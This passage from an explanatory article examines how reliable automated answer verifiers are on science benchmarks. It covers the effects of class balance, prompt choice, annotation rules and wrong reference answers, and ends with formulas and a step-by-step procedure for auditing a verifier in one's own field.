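Nearly nine in ten of the physics responses in Li and colleagues' set are correct, but this imbalance didn't inflate xVerify-8B's accuracy. Its recall on these responses is 92.7% and its specificity is about 91.7%, which would give an accuracy of 92.2% if half the responses were correct.

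Class balance matters a great deal when recall and specificity are far apart. In mathematics, the same verifier has a recall of 55.8% and a specificity of 96.2%:

| Share of responses that are correct | Accuracy of xVerify-8B in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92.2% |
| 36% (as in the benchmark) | 81.6% |
| 80% | 63.9% |

The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the responses come from a different model. A developer grading a strong model would see accuracy close to that in the last row. The verifier would appear much more accurate on a weak model, although it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

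The two sets by Yan and colleagues show the effect of choosing hard items most clearly, because they share question sources and a labelling process. xVerify-8B scores 8.9 points lower on the Hard set than on the main set, and CompassVerifier-32B scores 4.7 points lower. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the five models whose disagreements decided which items went into the Hard set, scores 30.0 points lower. Part of each drop could come from the Hard set's lower share of correct responses. The items for SCI-VerifyBench were selected in the same way, using CompassVerifier-32B but not xVerify-8B, which probably lowered CompassVerifier-32B's score there.

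The rewritten answers in SCI-VerifyBench can't account for all of xVerify-8B's physics errors either. It misjudged 222 of the 500 physics items, and only 150 of the 500 are rewrites, so it misjudged at least 72 of the 350 real responses, or 21%. Its error rate on physics in Li and colleagues' set is about 7%. Two likely reasons for the difference are selection by disagreement and the prompt that told models to leave the unit out of the final answer.

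Label faults probably explain a smaller part. xVerify-8B disagrees with 19.8% to 24.8% of the labels in SCI-VerifyBench, depending on the measurement. If the 80 cases that Zhao and colleagues reviewed are typical of the benchmark, doubtful labels account for roughly 7 points of that disagreement, and most of the rest would be the verifier's errors.

Training data also affects the comparison. CompassVerifier-32B beats xVerify-8B by 11.9 points on VerifierBench, which the CompassVerifier developers built. On the other benchmarks that tested both, its lead ranges from 0.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the benchmark and who ran the test. A trained verifier's score on a benchmark built by its own developers is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new material.

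### One model at 62%, 78% and 85%

Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, has three very different scores on VerifyBench-Hard. Yan and colleagues report 62.4%, Liu and colleagues 78.5%, and Zheng and colleagues 85.2%. Rejecting every response would score 70.9%, so the model looks worse than that strategy in the first paper and competent in the third.

A change in the dataset can't explain this. The May 2025 and February 2026 versions of the benchmark paper have the same item counts and the same scores for GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. xVerify-8B, which each group ran with its own standard prompt, scored 83.1%, 83.2% and 83.2% in the three papers. Zhao and colleagues use 978 items instead of 1,000 without explaining why, but 22 missing items can't change a score by more than about two points.

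The prompt explains most of the difference between the two results. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B with their own prompt and with the one supplied with the benchmark. With the benchmark's prompt they got about 63%, close to the original result, so switching prompts changed the score by about 15 points.

Their F1 scores imply that the model's recall was about 63% with the benchmark's prompt and 60% with theirs, while its specificity rose from about 64% to 86%. The new prompt therefore mainly made the model accept fewer wrong answers. The benchmark's instruction to ignore units and approximation may have made the model too lenient, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that instruction separately.

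Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt again and also let the model reason before its verdict, so it isn't clear which change added the last 6.7 points.

Zheng and colleagues' F1 scores aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Both groups give xVerify-8B an accuracy of 83.2% on VerifyBench-Hard, but Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 70.7, while Zheng and colleagues report 79.6. By the usual definition, an F1 of 79.6 with that accuracy would mean that the verifier correctly accepted about 328 responses, but the set has only 291 correct ones. Zheng and colleagues probably averaged the F1 for "correct" with the F1 for "incorrect", which would give about 79.5.

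No single prompt was best everywhere. Zheng and colleagues also ran eight models with a version of xVerify's prompt that allows reasoning. Four of the eight are shown here, with accuracy in percent:

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench: default prompt | SCI-VerifyBench: xVerify's prompt | VerifyBench-Hard: default prompt | VerifyBench-Hard: xVerify's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 78.2 | 76.7 | 88.7 | 75.4 |
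| GPT-oss-20B | 70.3 | 78.1 | 85.9 | 79.5 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 89.7 |

All eight did worse on VerifyBench-Hard with xVerify's prompt, but four of them did better on SCI-VerifyBench. GPT-oss-20B lost 6.4 points on VerifyBench-Hard and gained 7.8 on SCI-VerifyBench. The two SCI-Verifier models hardly changed, which is an advantage for users who need to adapt the prompt to their own questions. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that xVerify and another trained verifier couldn't follow the VerifyBench prompt at all.

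### Annotators with different rules

One reason no prompt does best on every benchmark may be that the benchmarks define correct answers differently. An alternative name for a compound can be wrong under VAR's rules but right under Li and colleagues', and an unsimplified formula can be wrong on VerifierBench but right on SCI-VerifyBench. A verifier that applies one fixed standard will lose points on some benchmarks, even if the standard is sensible.

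Zhao and colleagues start from this point in AutoVerifier. They argue that human labels reflect unstated assumptions about which answers should count as equivalent, and that a verifier has to learn these assumptions from its recurring errors. Their rules show how narrow the assumptions can be. In one example, the reference is a torque of 6.79 Nm and the response is just 6.79. The rule accepts the response only because the question already specifies newton metres and the response contains a single final number. If the response gives several final numbers or an unsupported unit, the rule returns no verdict.

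Upper and lower case can also change whether an answer is correct. In one question about corn genetics, the reference is AaCCRr and the response is AaCCrr, which is a different genotype. A checker that converts everything to lower case would treat them as the same. Zhao and colleagues found such pairs in their construction data and revised their rule to preserve case in genotypes, formulas and alloy names.

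The rules helped most where the language model was weakest. Adding them to GPT-5.4-Mini raised accuracy by 3.1 points on SCI-VerifyBench (95% interval 2.4 to 3.8) but by only 0.6 points on Yan and colleagues' main set. On the SCI-VerifyBench items that no rule covered, the language model was right 84.3% of the time. These items are the hardest to write rules for, so more rules of the same kind may not help much.

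### When the reference answer is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reference is right, but Gupta and Joshi collect several cases where it isn't. In one study, researchers built a set of wrong labels from answers that a model had apparently got wrong, but 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of questions that ask for database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Wrong references also affected 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

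Science benchmarks can also have unreliable reference answers. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, had reference answers that conflict with published research.

If the reference is wrong, even a verifier that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct response to that question. Verification benchmarks don't measure these errors, since most of their labels record whether the response matches the reference. Liu and colleagues even instruct the verifier, in their prompt, not to question the reference. That rule is reasonable for measuring how well a verifier compares answers, but someone has to check the references separately.

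The better the model, the more this matters. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, and a perfect verifier grades two models. Also suppose that errors in the references are unrelated to the models' errors, and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference:

| True share of correct answers | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 7% |
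| 95% | 90.3% | 9.8% | 49% |

Wrong references matter little for the weaker model, but they account for about half of the stronger model's apparent errors. A developer who studied those apparent errors to improve the stronger model would waste much of the effort, and training it on the reference answers to those questions would teach it some wrong answers.

### What a test leaves out

A benchmark's overall accuracy depends on how often each kind of answer appears in it. Suppose a verifier judges 96% of ordinary answers correctly but only 50% of answers that need some scientific equivalence, such as a second name for a compound. If s is the share of the second kind, the overall accuracy is (1 − s) × 96% + s × 50%:

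| Share of answers that need scientific equivalence | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 91.4% |
| 30% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 68.4% |

If such answers make up 10% of the benchmark but 60% of the answers to the user's own questions, a verifier with a reported accuracy of 91.4% is 68.4% accurate in use. A larger benchmark with the same mixture would make the reported figure more precise, but no closer to the accuracy the user would get.

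The example is close to GPT-5's mathematics results on SCI-VerifyBench. GPT-5 scored 82.6% overall, with very high accuracy on real responses but less than 50% on the rewrites.

A benchmark score can also understate a verifier's accuracy in use, since SCI-VerifyBench consists of deliberately difficult items. A teacher whose chemistry questions all specify the unit and ask for a common name may see few difficult answers, so a verifier could do better in class than on the benchmark. Without an estimate of s for the intended use, a score, whether high or low, is not enough to tell how accurate the verifier will be there.

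### How a verifier can create a gap between two equal models

Most people who run a verifier want to know how good a model is. If the model is right with probability p, the verifier accepts its correct answers at a rate equal to recall, and its incorrect ones at a rate of 1 minus specificity. The observed score is therefore:

observed score = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A writes its answers in the same form as the references. Model B often uses a different unit or a systematic chemical name. The verifier has a specificity of 95% for both, but its recall is 98% for A and 70% for B:

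| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 686 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 15 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Observed score | 70.1% | 50.5% |

The models are equally good, but a leaderboard would put A almost 20 points ahead. The verifier's accuracy over all 2,000 responses is 87.3%, which looks respectable but doesn't show that its errors favor A.

The formula can be turned around to estimate the true score:

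p = (observed score − 1 + specificity) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the right recall for each model, the formula gives 70% for both. But recall measured on a mixture of the two models' responses is 84%, and the formula then gives 82% for A and 58% for B, an even wider gap. A correction only works if recall and specificity are measured on responses from the model being graded.

If a verifier's recall and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, it ranks the models correctly even though their scores are wrong. So a mediocre verifier may be good enough for comparing models that write their answers in similar ways.

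The formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, also affects training. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a verifier's errors are random, the learning signal is multiplied by this number, which is 0.93 for A and 0.65 for B. This usually slows learning but doesn't stop it.

However, errors that depend on an answer's form aren't random. If a verifier rejects inverse centimetres, the model can get more reward by avoiding them. This may be harmless if the model switches to another correct unit, but it will lose reward on any question where it doesn't. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, fixing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

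### Rule-based checkers on science questions

Rule-based checkers are the clearest example of a tool that works much less well outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, gives these checkers an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. The survey takes both ranges from the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct science answers.

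If a model is right 70% of the time in both subjects, and the checker accepts no wrong answers, the model will score 60% to 65% in mathematics but only 25% to 41% in science. Someone comparing these scores might conclude that the model knows far less science than mathematics.

The range doesn't show which forms of scientific answer caused the rejections. Many science answers are words or phrases, which a mathematics library isn't built to compare, so the low recall may have little to do with unit conversions or chemical notation. The low recall is still a good reason not to use such a checker alone on science questions.

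### The case for trusting a strong general model

These problems may mostly affect small or old verifiers. GPT-5 scores 91.8% on VerifierBench and 90.4% on VerifyBench-Hard, though it wasn't trained specifically for either. With the benchmarks' official prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini scores 90.8% and 90.3% on the same two benchmarks, and 96.3% on Yan and colleagues' main set. It also seems less sensitive to prompts than older models. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the official prompts with their own, its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. More capable models have come out since and will probably do better.

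These results are good evidence that a strong general model can correctly check most of the answers in the two sets, including many that earlier models misjudged. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to wrong labels. For a course with standard questions and clear answer formats, such a model may well be enough.

The evidence is weaker for specialized scientific answers, because neither set scores them separately. On SCI-VerifyBench, GPT-5 scores 84.9% overall and 74.6% in physics, while GPT-5.4-Mini scores 86.8% overall. Doubtful rewrites may account for some of the lost points. A researcher who needs to know whether a verifier can tell a drug from its salt will have to test that directly.

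### Auditing a verifier in one's own field

A useful audit takes a few hundred labelled responses and people who know the subject. These steps address the problems described above:

1. Write down what counts as correct before looking at any verdicts. The rules should cover units, rounding, alternative names and whatever else matters in the field, such as whether a salt is an acceptable answer when the reference is the free compound.
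2. Collect responses from the models that the verifier will grade, and preferably only one response per question.
3. Have two people label each response without seeing the verifier's verdict. Give them a separate label for faulty questions and references.
4. Run the verifier with the exact prompt and settings planned for use, and count missing verdicts separately.
5. Calculate recall and specificity for each answer form and each model.
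6. Construct extra test pairs for forms that are important but rare, both equivalent and not equivalent, and report those results separately.
7. Weight the results by how often each form is likely to appear in use.

The second step matters because a verifier that misjudges one response to a question is more likely to misjudge others to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to one question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, the usual formula for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.7. So 400 responses, eight to each of 50 questions, give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 85 responses to different questions.

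Language models can't easily replace the human labellers in the third step. Gupta and Joshi also report that nine leading LLM judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All the models on a panel could therefore agree on a wrong label.

The number of labels depends on the precision required. For a 95% margin of error m, the number of truly correct responses needed to measure a recall of r is about 3.84 × r × (1 − r) / m²:

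| Recall | Correct responses for ±5 points | Correct responses for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 |
| 70% | 323 | 897 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 |

Measuring specificity takes the same numbers of incorrect responses. If only 30% of the responses are correct, measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes about 460 responses in total. Reporting each form separately takes a sample of this size for each one, so it makes sense to choose the two or three forms that matter most. Running two verifiers on the same responses helps when comparing them, because the difference between their scores is then more precise than either score.

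Labelling separate samples of accepted and rejected responses can help find rare mistakes. Suppose a verifier has judged 10,000 responses, accepting 4,000 and rejecting 6,000. People label 200 from each group and find that 10 of the accepted responses are wrong and 60 of the rejected ones are right. Scaled up, this gives:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 3,800 | 1,800 | 5,600 |
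| Truly incorrect | 200 | 4,200 | 4,400 |

Recall is 3,800 / 5,600, or 68%, and specificity is 4,200 / 4,400, or 95%. The model's true score is about 56%, not the verifier's reported 40%. The sample must be scaled back up in this way because counting the 400 labels directly would give a recall of 76%. This many false rejections is plausible, since Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

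An audit can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded became stronger. A verifier with a reference may be more reliable, but a new model can still write its answers in forms that the old one never used. Labelling a fresh sample is therefore worthwhile whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.
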